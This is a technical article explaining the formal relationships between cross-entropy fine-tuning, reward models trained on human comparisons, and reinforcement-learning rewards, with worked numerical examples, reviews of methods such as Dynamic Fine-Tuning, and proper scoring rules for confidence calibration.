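# How training losses, human ratings and reinforcement rewards are formally related

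## The three training signals and the question of a common form

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, and every adjustment needs a signal, a measurable quantity that separates better parameters from worse ones. Developers mainly use three kinds of signal. The first is example text, which the model has to predict. The second is human judgement, in which people score the model's answers or pick the better of two. The third is a reward, a number that a program or another network assigns to an answer the model has just produced.

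Developers usually train a single model on all three signals. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training (roughly, everything after the first long run over web text) into supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning on human judgements, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. The methods have different histories and notation, and textbooks tend to give them separate chapters. Whether they are one method in three notations is a mathematical question with practical consequences. A developer who knows that two signals are equivalent can pick the cheaper one, but wrongly assuming they are equivalent will lead to a different model from the one planned.

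### Contexts, outputs and policies

The context x is the input the model has before it answers, usually a prompt. The output y is the model's whole answer, unless we are discussing a single token. A policy π(y|x) is the model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs given a context. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

No model stores a probability for every possible answer. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, accordingly write the probability of an answer with m tokens as a product:

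π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which is one reason why log-probabilities turn up in nearly every formula below.

Suppose a model is given the prompt "Name a prime number between 20 and 40" and only ever gives one of three answers, A ("27"), B ("29") or C ("31"), where each digit is one token. The first token is 2 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1. After a 2, the model writes 7 with probability 2/3 and 9 with probability 1/3. After a 3, it always writes 1. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so A has probability 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, B has 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, and C has 0.1. A is wrong, since 27 is 3 × 9, while B and C are right. The model before the training step under discussion is the reference policy, π₀. Its pass rate, the probability that one sampled answer is correct, is 0.4.

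### What each signal consists of

For the first signal, developers collect pairs of a context and a good answer. The formula is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the example answers:

L(π) = −E[log π(y|x)], with (x, y) drawn from the data

E[…] stands for an average. If the example is B, the loss at the start is −log 0.3 = 1.20 (all logarithms are natural), of which the first digit contributes 0.11 and the second 1.10, up to rounding. One update moves the parameters a small distance along the gradient ∇log π(y|x), the list of partial derivatives with respect to the parameters. This raises the log-probability of the example and, because probabilities sum to one, lowers the total probability of the other answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* that pretraining on web text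 minimises the same loss, but with an empty context and different data.

Human judgement needs an extra stage. A comparison is a context with two answers, y⁺ and y⁻, and a person's statement that y⁺ is better. A rating is a person's absolute score for one answer. Neither yields a direction for the language model's parameters by itself, so the usual procedure first trains a second network, the reward model, which takes a context and an answer and returns a number r(x,y). For comparisons the loss is

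−E[log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The σ comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption about how a difference in quality determines the probability of winning. If the reward model scores "29" one point above "27", it gives "29" a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. An update widens the gap between the two scores and does not change the language model. When the human data are ratings, the reward model can fit them directly, for instance by least squares.

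The comparison loss is also a cross-entropy. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) derives it that way, with σ as the two-option case of the function that language models use to turn scores into token probabilities. The loss trains the reward model to predict which of two answers a person chose, rather than to predict the answer itself, as in fine-tuning. This step leaves the language model unchanged. In a later stage, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

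That later stage uses the third signal, and so does training on verifiable rewards, where the number comes from a program and is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Here developers collect contexts and a way of scoring, but no answers; the model supplies those. The objective is the expected reward:

J(π) = E[r(x,y)], with x drawn from the prompts and y from π(y|x)

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, J is 0.4 in the example. J is an average over the model's own outputs, so evaluating this reinforcement learning objective requires fresh samples from the model during training, while the likelihood objectives need none (*Large Language Models*, 2026).

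How does one climb J, when the parameters determine which answers get sampled in the first place? For a single context the derivation takes two lines:

∇J = Σ r(x,y) ∇π(y|x)

∇J = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x) = E[r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x)]

The sums run over all outputs y, and the last average is over outputs from the policy. The first line holds because the reward does not depend on the parameters. The second line uses ∇log π = ∇π/π, which Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, call a "trivial equality from calculus". The result is the policy gradient. REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, follows this gradient by sampling an answer, scoring it, and taking the step that cross-entropy training would take on that answer, multiplied by the reward.

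If the reward is 1 for every output, J is always 1 and its gradient is zero, so the average of ∇log π under the policy is also zero. Subtracting any number b from all the rewards in a context therefore leaves the average update unchanged, provided that b does not depend on the sampled answer. The number b is called a baseline, and the difference r − b is called an advantage. A good baseline makes the individual updates less noisy.

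Lambert contrasts supervised fine-tuning, "a per-token update", with human-feedback training, which works on the whole response. The product formula reduces this contrast, because the per-token terms sum to the log-probability of the whole response, so both methods adjust the same quantity. They differ in the multiplier. A reward for the whole response multiplies every token's term by the same number, which may be zero or, after subtracting a baseline, negative. Plain cross-entropy multiplies every token's term by 1, whatever the model would have written.

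### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Much of the argument about equivalence turns on a measure of the gap between two distributions, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, which is not symmetric. Write q for a target distribution and π for the policy:

forward: KL(q‖π) = Σ q(y|x) log [q(y|x) / π(y|x)]

reverse: KL(π‖q) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / q(y|x)]

The forward divergence averages over the target's outputs, the reverse one over the policy's own. (The names are not stable in the literature. Zeng and colleagues at one point attach "forward" to the divergence of a policy from its default policy, which is the reverse one in the sense used here. The order of the two arguments is the safer guide.)

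Suppose the target gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49, and compare two imperfect policies.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Even: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Narrow: 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

The even policy is much closer to the target by the forward measure, but the narrow policy is closer by the reverse measure. The forward measure heavily penalises the narrow policy because it hardly ever produces C, which the target produces about half the time. The reverse measure penalises the even policy because it gives the wrong answer a third of the time, while the target almost never does. Zeng and colleagues describe minimising the forward divergence as mode covering, because the policy spreads over everything the target does. They describe minimising the reverse divergence as mode seeking, because the policy can settle on part of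 the target and ignore the rest.

Cross-entropy belongs on the forward side. As Song and colleagues note, for fixed data the loss differs from the forward KL divergence only by a constant. Let the data contain B and C equally often. The cross-entropy of the reference policy is then 1.75, the data's own entropy is 0.69, and the forward divergence is the difference, 1.06. Training can shrink the 1.06 and can do nothing about the 0.69. (The reverse divergence for the same pair is infinite, because the policy produces A and the data never do.)

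The reverse divergence appears in reinforcement learning. When developers train against a reward model, they commonly maximise the expected reward minus β KL(π‖π₀), where the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference policy π₀. Ordinary post-training therefore uses both divergences, which measure gaps to different distributions and average over different outputs.

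### The proposal, and three ways for it to be true

We can test whether every training signal consists of a reward function r(x,y) and a rule that turns it into an objective. For verifiable rewards, r is the checking program, and the rule averages r over the policy's outputs. For comparisons, the reward model estimates r, and the rule subtracts the KL penalty. When the signal is a set of example answers, r could be 1 for the answer in the data and 0 for all others, with a rule that averages log-probabilities.

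There is already agreement that some training signals can be written in a common form. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a reward R(x,y) that may encode task metrics, human preference scores, constraint violations or automatic checks. The list omits example text, which is harder to express as a reward.

The proposal is trivially true if the rule may be anything, because one can then take any loss and call it the rule. The claim has content only if the rules come from a short list and r is a function of context and output that is fixed in advance and does not change with the model's parameters. Even then, "the two signals are equivalent" can mean three things.

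Calling two training signals equivalent can mean that they have the same objective, so that the two formulas give the same value for every policy, up to a constant or a positive factor. Cross-entropy and forward KL divergence are equivalent in this sense. In principle, a developer would get the same result with either one, whether the optimization is exact or approximate and whether the network is large or small.

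A weaker claim is that they have the same optimum. Two objectives can rank imperfect policies differently and still agree on the best one. Davis and Recht show that several popular algorithms for training with correct-or-incorrect rewards maximise different increasing functions of the pass rate. One maximises the pass rate itself, and another maximises roughly its logarithm. If the model can put all its probability on correct answers for every prompt, each of these objectives reaches its maximum at exactly the policies that do so. Davis and Recht compare this to the choice between two standard losses for classifiers, which agree when a perfect classifier exists. Real models fall short of the optimum, though, and when there are many prompts, the choice of function affects which ones training emphasises most.

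The third claim, that the objectives have the same gradient, needs the most care. If two gradients agree at every setting of the parameters, the objectives differ only by a constant, which is the strong claim again. Papers often show instead that the gradients agree at the current parameters, with some weight or target frozen for one step and recomputed before the next. This kind of agreement means that one piece of code can run both methods, but it does not show where many steps of training will lead. Song and colleagues, for example, built a single trainer in which pretraining text, example answers and sampled answers all pass through one loss and differ only in the weight on each token.

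Even when two methods have the same gradient, they usually agree only on average. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that a linear version of SPIN, a method that trains a model to favour human examples over its own samples, has exactly the same gradient as supervised fine-tuning. The extra term in SPIN is the average of ∇log π under the policy, which is zero by the baseline identity. A finite batch of samples will not average to zero, so SPIN takes noisier steps in the same mean direction. The paper also proves that reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning reaches the same optimal policy as fitting the preference comparisons directly. This result needs stronger assumptions, including exact optimisation, and the paper contrasts it with several published experiments in which the two procedures did not perform equally well.

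The distinction matters for reading the literature. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, make about the boldest version of the claim, that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning "optimize a single Common Objective". Their objective is

E[r(x,y)] − μ KL(q‖π)

where q is the distribution of the example answers and μ is a weight of zero or more. This is a sum. Reinforcement learning climbs the first term and fine-tuning climbs the second, and with μ = 0 the examples drop out altogether. One can certainly write a single gradient formula for a sum, and Lv and colleagues put theirs to use in an algorithm that switches between the two signals according to how often the model solves a problem. But two terms in one sum are not thereby the same term. They have shown a common form for the gradient, which is the weakest of the three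 claims.

### One step on the same answer

The prime-number example shows how two signals can agree in one sense and differ in another. For simplicity, each answer has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The gradient of log π(B) with respect to the three scores is then −0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and −0.1 for C. The step size is 1.

If the data contain the answer "29", a cross-entropy step adds those three numbers to the scores. If the model instead samples "29" and a checking program returns a reward of 1, the policy-gradient step adds the same three numbers multiplied by 1. The resulting probabilities are identical, as the second and third columns of figures show.

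| Answer | Start | Cross-entropy step on B | Policy-gradient step on a sampled B | Policy-gradient step, averaged over samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "27" (wrong) | 0.600 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.504 |
| B, "29" (right) | 0.300 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.383 |
| C, "31" (right) | 0.100 | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.113 |

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats fine-tuning as a special case of the policy gradient in which the answers come from a fixed dataset and every advantage is set to 1.

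The agreement ends in the last column. The model samples B three times in ten. Six times in ten it samples A and gets a reward of 0, so its scores do not change. One time in ten it samples C, which the checker also rewards. The average change to the scores is −0.24 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.06 for C. The score of C, a correct answer, therefore rises under the reward but falls under cross-entropy on B, which lowers the score of every answer other than "29", including "31".

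The two objectives also have different optima. Cross-entropy on B alone is minimized when B has probability 1. The expected reward is maximized whenever A has probability 0, however the remaining probability is split between B and C, so the cross-entropy optimum is one of many reward optima. They also differ in what the model can learn, because example text supplies correct answers, while reward training relies on the model to sample them. If the reference policy had given no probability to B or C, it would never have sampled a correct answer, and the policy gradient would have stayed at zero. Davis and Recht make the general point that no refinement of the method can make up for a base model that cannot produce correct answers, unless someone supplies them.

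Even the match between the two single steps depends on the choice of baseline. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes ordinary fine-tuning as a policy gradient with a baseline of zero, and proposes the model's current success probability as a better one. With that baseline, 0.4 here, a sampled B has an advantage of 0.6 and the step raises B's probability to 0.47 instead of 0.59, while sampling A now lowers A's probability. The new baseline leaves the average update unchanged in reinforcement learning but changes it with fixed examples, because the baseline cancels on average only when answers are drawn from the policy.

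Changing the reward can make the average updates agree. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this by rewriting the fine-tuning gradient as a policy gradient. The reward is 1 for an exact match with the example and 0 otherwise, multiplied by 1/π(y|x) to compensate for how rarely the model samples the example. At the start, B has probability 0.3, so a sampled "29" needs a reward of 1/0.3 = 3.33. After one step, B has probability 0.59, and the same answer to the same prompt needs a reward of 1.69.

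## Why cross-entropy is not the expected value of a fixed reward

The reward for "29" drops from 3.33 to 1.69 after one update, so it depends on the model as well as on the context and the output. Wu and colleagues could not have avoided this in general by choosing a different reward, because when the data contain two different answers to the same prompt, no r(x,y) fixed before training starts makes cross-entropy training equivalent to maximising an expected reward.

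### The argument from linearity

Take one context, and let the policy be any distribution over the possible outputs.

1. The expected reward is linear in the policy. In the example it is π(A)r(A) + π(B)r(B) + π(C)r(C), a weighted average of three fixed numbers.
2. A weighted average reaches its maximum exactly when all the weight lies on the largest numbers. The optimal policies are therefore all the distributions over the top-scoring outputs.
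3. Cross-entropy has exactly one optimum, the data distribution, because it equals the forward KL divergence plus a constant, and that divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. (Statisticians know this as a property of the logarithmic scoring rule.)
4. Suppose the data contain two or more answers. A fixed reward under which the data distribution is optimal must give all of them the same top score. But then a policy that always gives one of them is optimal too.

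If the data contain more than one answer, no fixed reward has the data distribution as its only optimal policy. Suppose the data contain B and C equally often, and the reward is 1 for both and 0 for A. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of (0, 0.5, 0.5) has an expected reward of 1 and a cross-entropy of 0.69. The policy (0, 0.9, 0.1) also has an expected reward of 1, but its cross-entropy is 1.20. A policy that always answers B still has an expected reward of 1, but its cross-entropy is infinite. If the data favoured B over C by 70 to 30, B and C would still need equal rewards for the data distribution to be optimal, because with unequal rewards the only optimal policy would be to always give the higher-reward answer.

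The problem is worse in pretraining. If the data distribution gives every possible text a nonzero probability, then every text must have the same maximum reward. The reward is therefore constant, and every policy is optimal.

The mathematics is old, and several papers use it. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) proves that expected reward is linear in the probabilities for a single next token, and concludes that a policy which always writes the same token attains the maximum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the optimal policy is unique only if a single output has the top score. If several outputs tie, infinitely many policies are optimal, all with the same expected reward. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, prove a general version for Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent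 that acts over many steps. Their counterexample is the goal of behaving as randomly as possible. It works because every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, and no deterministic policy achieves that goal.

The conclusion depends on letting the policy be any distribution. If a model must always give B and C equal probability, its unique optimum under the tied reward is (0, 0.5, 0.5), but only because of that restriction. The conclusion also assumes that the objective is expected reward alone, since an added term, such as a KL penalty, can break the ties.

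### When the data contain a single answer

If the only example is B, a fixed reward of 1 for "29" and 0 for everything else has the same optimum as cross-entropy, namely a policy that always says "29". The expected reward is then π(B) and the cross-entropy is −log π(B), so the two average updates point the same way and differ only in size, by the factor π(B). At the start, the average policy-gradient step under the exact-match reward is (−0.18, 0.21, −0.03), which is 0.3 times the cross-entropy step on B. (This is why, as Davis and Recht remark, one could in principle do supervised learning by sampling until the model happens to produce the example, and only then taking a step.)

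The two gradients point in the same direction for a single prompt, but generally not when summed over many prompts. Suppose the model gives the example answer probability 0.3 on one prompt and 0.01 on another. The expected reward multiplies the two log-probability gradients by 0.3 and 0.01, whereas cross-entropy multiplies both by 1. Cross-entropy therefore gives the second prompt, relative to the first, thirty times as much weight as the expected reward does. This difference affects the final model only if the model cannot fit every example.

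### The same gradient, with a reward that moves

The usual repair lets the reward depend on the policy. Write p(y|x) for the data distribution. Multiplying and dividing by π(y|x) turns the cross-entropy gradient into an average over the model's own outputs:

−∇L = Σ p(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = E[(p(y|x)/π(y|x)) ∇log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π

The right-hand side is a policy gradient with the ratio p/π in place of the reward. The equality holds as long as the policy gives some probability to every answer in the data. When the data contain only B, the ratio for B is 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33, as before. The model samples B with probability 0.3, and 0.3 × (1/0.3) = 1, so the average step is the full cross-entropy step.

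With B and C equally common in the data, the ratio is 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 for B and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for C. The ratio is larger for the answer the model underproduces more, so the update moves the policy towards a mixture. Once the policy reaches (0, 0.5, 0.5), both ratios are 1, so the reward is constant and the average update is zero. Training to the end with the ratios frozen at their first values would have taught the model to say "31" every time.

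Now treat the ratio as a reward in earnest and ask for its expected value:

E[p(y|x)/π(y|x)] = Σ π(y|x) × p(y|x)/π(y|x) = Σ p(y|x) = 1

The policy cancels. Every policy that covers the data has an expected "reward" of exactly 1, so there is nothing to maximise. How can an objective that never changes have a useful gradient? It doesn't. When the reward depends on the parameters, the full gradient of its expectation has two parts:

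∇E[r] = E[∇r] + E[r ∇log π]

When r = p/π, the gradient of the expected reward has two parts that cancel exactly, one from differentiating r and one from differentiating the sampling distribution π. Training uses only the second part, so the identity holds for the gradients at the current parameters but not for the objectives.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) made this point in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, before the recent interest in fine-tuning as reinforcement learning. They trained models towards target distributions specified by a formula, using updates of the p/π type, and state that such training does not maximise the average of the ratio. That average stays the same as the model changes and is known in advance, up to the target's normalising constant, so they used it as a baseline, which should be close to the average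 reward. In their experiments, which controlled the topic, sentiment and gender balance of generated text, subtracting this baseline made training more stable and more sample-efficient. They also show that a reward can depend on the policy without breaking the link with an objective. When the reward includes a KL penalty, the discarded part of the gradient averages to zero.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

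Wu and colleagues regard the factor 1/π as a defect that explains why fine-tuned models often generalise worse than models trained by reinforcement learning. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning or DFT, multiplies the loss by the probability that the factor divides by:

−sg[π(y|x)] log π(y|x)

The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means that the bracketed value is treated as a constant in differentiation. The gradient becomes −∇π(y|x), so training maximizes the probability of the example instead of its logarithm. For a single example, this is exactly the policy gradient for a reward of 1 on an exact match.

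In practice the formula fails on long answers. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and multiplying the loss by that number leaves almost no training signal. Wu and colleagues therefore weight each token by its own probability. For the answer "29", the weights are 0.9 on the first digit and 0.33 on the second, whereas cross-entropy gives both digits a weight of 1. The objective becomes the sum of the token probabilities, which equals the expected number of sampled tokens that match the example when each is sampled given the example's earlier tokens. This is quite different from the expected reward of an answer that the model writes by itself.

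The main experiment trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of mathematics problems, and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Cross-entropy | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
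| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

These are large gains for a one-line change, but it is less clear that the reward analysis explains them. The derivation supports weighting by the probability of the whole answer. When Wu and colleagues tried this on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 15.75, slightly below the untrained model. Weighting each token by its own probability scored 31.58.

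The diagnosis that the ratio 1/π causes unbounded variance, which *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) repeats, is also doubtful. The ratio does grow without bound as the example becomes less probable, but the variance arises in a procedure that samples answers from the model and updates only when one matches the example. Ordinary fine-tuning reads the example from a file. In the three-answer model, the cross-entropy step on B's score is 1 − π(B), which is 0.7 at the start and can never exceed 1, because the gradient that 1/π multiplies shrinks as fast as 1/π grows. Cross-entropy does give improbable examples far more weight than the exact-match reward does, and whether that is harmful depends on whether those examples are worth learning.

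Wu and colleagues' test on factual questions fits this reading. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia, cross-entropy raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, and DFT lowered it to 30.14%. The model gives low probability to facts it doesn't know, so DFT reduces their weight. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found the same division across 8 base models and 27 benchmarks. Objectives that favour already probable tokens, including the plain probability that DFT maximises, beat cross-entropy where the base model was already strong and lost to it where the model was weak. Neither kind of objective was consistently better where the model was of intermediate strength. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, in a controlled synthetic setting, DFT had a smaller generalisation gap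 but a limited ability to fit highly complex data.

A more basic objection is that DFT's optimum puts all the probability on one token. Averaged over the data at one token position, the DFT gradient is the gradient of Σ p(v)π(v), where v runs over the possible next tokens, p(v) is the token's frequency in the data and π(v) is the probability the model gives it. This sum is the expected value of a fixed reward, p(v), so DFT has the fixed reward that cross-entropy lacks. As with any fixed reward, the expected value is linear in π, so it is highest when all the probability is on the token with the largest p(v). *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result differently, by assuming that training reaches the optimum of the frozen loss before each recomputation of the weights. Each round then multiplies the policy by the data distribution. Suppose 60% of the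 examples are "29" and 40% are "31", and the model initially gives the first digit 2 a probability of 0.9. Cross-entropy lowers this to 0.6, the digit's frequency in the data. DFT raises it to 0.93 after one such round and 0.998 after ten.

Real training takes small steps and stops early, but the measured changes are in the predicted direction. Hu and colleagues found that during training DFT raised the probability of the top token fastest and moved furthest from the initial model. *PriFT* (2026) reports that, in one training example, many of the probable tokens rose to a probability of nearly one while improbable ones stayed near zero. Wu and colleagues had noticed the same polarisation and thought it healthy, because the neglected tokens were mostly connectives and punctuation. The polarisation may also account for some of the benchmark gains. Wu and colleagues scored answers sampled at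 temperature 1.0, which leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged, and a sharper policy makes fewer random errors in a long solution.

Later methods keep the token weights but prevent them from changing as the model trains. *PriFT* computes them once, from the frozen initial model. Hu and colleagues show that the optimum is then a fixed distribution proportional to the data distribution times the frozen model's distribution, so the probability of the digit 2 settles at 0.93. Their method also uses a frozen copy, but gives it the correct final answer, so that tokens leading towards that answer get more weight.

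### A game between a policy and a reward

Zahavy and colleagues offer a more principled way to keep the word "reward". They consider goals that are convex functions of how often an agent does each thing, a class that includes both cross-entropy and (as the special case of a linear function) ordinary expected reward. Convex duality rewrites any such goal as a contest between two players, one choosing the policy and the other choosing the reward. For cross-entropy, in its forward-KL form, the rewriting is

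KL(p‖π) = max over r ≥ 0 of {1 + E_data[log r(x,y)] − E_π[r(x,y)]}

For any fixed r, the policy affects only the last term, so it lowers the expression in braces by raising its expected reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward player raises the expression by giving high rewards to answers in the data and low rewards to the policy's answers. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives its best choice, r = p/π, the same ratio as in the weighted gradient. At the start of the B-and-C example, the ratios are 0, 1.67 and 5, and the expression equals 1.06, the forward divergence calculated earlier.

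If each player responded fully to the other's last move, the process would not converge. Zahavy and colleagues instead compute the reward from the average of all the policies so far, and prove that this average converges to the optimum. The reference policy counts as the first. The reward for C is highest, so the second policy always says "31". The average is now (0.3, 0.15, 0.55), which makes B the scarce answer, so the third policy always says "29". From then on, the policies alternate between "31" and "29". After a hundred rounds the average is about (0.006, 0.498, 0.496), although each of the hundred trained policies only ever gives one answer. To use the result, one would pick a past policy at random for each answer.

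Their convergence guarantee assumes bounded rewards, but p/π can grow without limit as π approaches zero. Language-model training avoids both this problem and the need to store old policies by taking much smaller turns. If the policy takes a single gradient step and the reward player then recomputes p/π from the latest policy, the game is ordinary cross-entropy training.

*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a related construction to argue that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of learning a reward. The derivation starts from a game with a KL penalty, measures the gap to the examples by total variation distance, and replaces the convex conjugate of that distance with the identity function. This replacement is valid only on a bounded interval, but the paper's rewards are built from log-probabilities and have no bounds. Without the bounds, the formula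 corresponds to a penalty that is infinite unless the policy matches the data exactly. The link to cross-entropy still holds, but it no longer involves total variation. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) establishes the link more cleanly by proving that the objective of IQ-Learn, a method for inferring rewards from demonstrations, equals the log-likelihood of the example tokens when its conjugate is linear and there is no discounting. In both papers, the reward is learned in training rather than supplied beforehand.

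### The cost of a reward that depends on the learner

Once the reward may depend on the policy, every smooth objective has one. Let F be any differentiable function of the output probabilities. The chain rule gives

∇F = Σ (∂F/∂π(y|x)) ∇π(y|x) = E[(∂F/∂π(y|x)) ∇log π(y|x)]

so the partial derivative of F serves as the "reward" for y. For cross-entropy it is p/π. For a goal of maximum randomness it is −log π − 1. The statement that fine-tuning is reinforcement learning with an implicit, policy-dependent reward is therefore correct but nearly empty, as it would be just as correct of a loss that trained the model to answer at random.

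A developer can also use a fixed reward to compare models, by writing down a rule that gives 1 for a prime between 20 and 40, applying it to both models, and comparing their averages. The ratio p/π doesn't allow this comparison because it changes with the model. With B as the only example, the ratio for "29" is 3.33 for a model that outputs it 30% of the time and 1.11 for one that outputs it 90% of the time, and both models average exactly 1. The developer needs the cross-entropy to tell which model has learnt more.

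## Rewards made from log-probabilities

Cross-entropy does have a fixed reward if the output is the model's whole list of probabilities, rather than one answer drawn from the list. The model then works as a forecaster. It receives the prompt x and states a distribution q over the possible answers, the data reveal an answer a, and the forecast earns

r(x, a, q) = log q(a)

The context must include a, which the model is not given before it outputs q. The formula does not change during training, and the average reward over the data equals the negative cross-entropy.

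The same interpretation applies to long texts, where each token is the outcome of a separate forecast. But the reward is for predicting the text, even when the text is wrong. If 60% of the people who wrote the data had mistakenly answered "27", the best forecast would give "27" a probability of 0.6, and a developer who sampled answers from that forecast would get "27" six times in ten.

### Proper scoring rules

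A scoring rule assigns a number to a stated distribution and an outcome. It is proper if no statement has a higher expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other statement has a lower one. (Many statisticians flip the sign and minimise.)

The proof for the logarithmic rule needs only the inequality log z ≤ z − 1, which is an equality only at z = 1. Let p be the true distribution, and sum over the outcomes that p allows. The expected score of q minus the expected score of p is

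Σ p(a) log [q(a)/p(a)] ≤ Σ p(a) [q(a)/p(a) − 1] = Σ q(a) − 1 ≤ 0

The size of the difference is the forward KL divergence, which is zero only if q = p. The proof takes p as given, so it does not cover forecasts that influence their own outcome.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecast of 0.70 scores log 0.70 = −0.357 if it happens and log 0.30 = −1.204 if it doesn't, for an expected score of −0.611. A forecast of 0.99 scores slightly higher if the event happens (−0.010) but far lower if it doesn't (−4.605), so its expected score is −1.389. That is worse than a forecast of 0.50, which scores −0.693 either way.

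This is consistent with the linearity argument. The expected reward is still linear in the policy, but each output is now a forecast. A single forecast has the highest score, and that forecast contains the mixture of answers.

Suppose instead that the model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If "yes" is correct 70% of the time and the model answers "yes" with probability s, its expected reward is 0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4s. Answering "yes" 70% of the time earns 0.58 on average, and always answering "yes" earns 0.70. Expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the most likely answer, so training on this reward gradually stops its probabilities from reflecting the 30% chance that the answer is "no".

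### Adding a scoring rule to reinforcement learning

A model can also write its forecast down. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer followed by a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward was

r = k − (c − k)²

where k is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term is the Brier score, which is also strictly proper. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward, since the model samples the confidence as text, like everything else it writes.

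If an answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence c, the expected reward is p² − (c − p)². Whatever the answer, the expected reward is highest when the confidence is honest (c = p), and it then equals p², which is larger for better answers. A hopeless answer given with confidence 0 therefore earns less than a better answer given with honest confidence, even though it gets a perfect Brier score.

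The logarithmic rule fails this test. With the same bonus for correctness, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right has an expected reward of p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is 0 for an answer certain to be wrong and −0.31 for one with a 30% chance of being right, so a sincere attempt earns more than a deliberately wrong answer only when its chance of success is above about 65%. A larger bonus lowers the threshold, but Damani and colleagues show that no finite bonus removes it, because the logarithmic score has no lower bound.

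They tested this on a toy task in which a model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next draw. It may also give an invalid answer with confidence 0. Under the logarithmic reward, the model gave the invalid answer almost every time and its accuracy was zero, compared with 34.4% under the Brier reward. The collapse did not happen on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. There, the logarithmic reward did only slightly worse than the Brier reward (59.5% accuracy against 62.1%). The bonus for correctness is still necessary, since accuracy on HotpotQA also fell to zero when they trained on the Brier score alone, over the whole response.

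The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of them. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. This error was 0.37 with the correct-or-not reward and 0.03 with the Brier term, at almost the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). The prompt also asks for an analysis of uncertainty before the confidence, which could account for some of the difference. The analysis without the Brier term only lowered the error to 0.34, while the Brier term without the analysis lowered it to 0.09.

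The benefit was smaller in other tests. On six other datasets, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the correct-or-not reward and 0.40 for the untrained model. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, apply a scoring rule to probabilities that the model computes rather than writes. Their model returns a probability q(a) for each option in a given list. In one variant it samples 32 options from its own distribution, and each earns its correctness d(a), which is 1 or 0, minus the probability the model gave it. A confident mistake is therefore the most expensive outcome. Averaged over samples, with the reward held constant, the update is

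Σ q(a) [d(a) − q(a)] ∇log q(a) = Σ [d(a) − q(a)] ∇q(a) = −½ ∇ Σ [q(a) − d(a)]²

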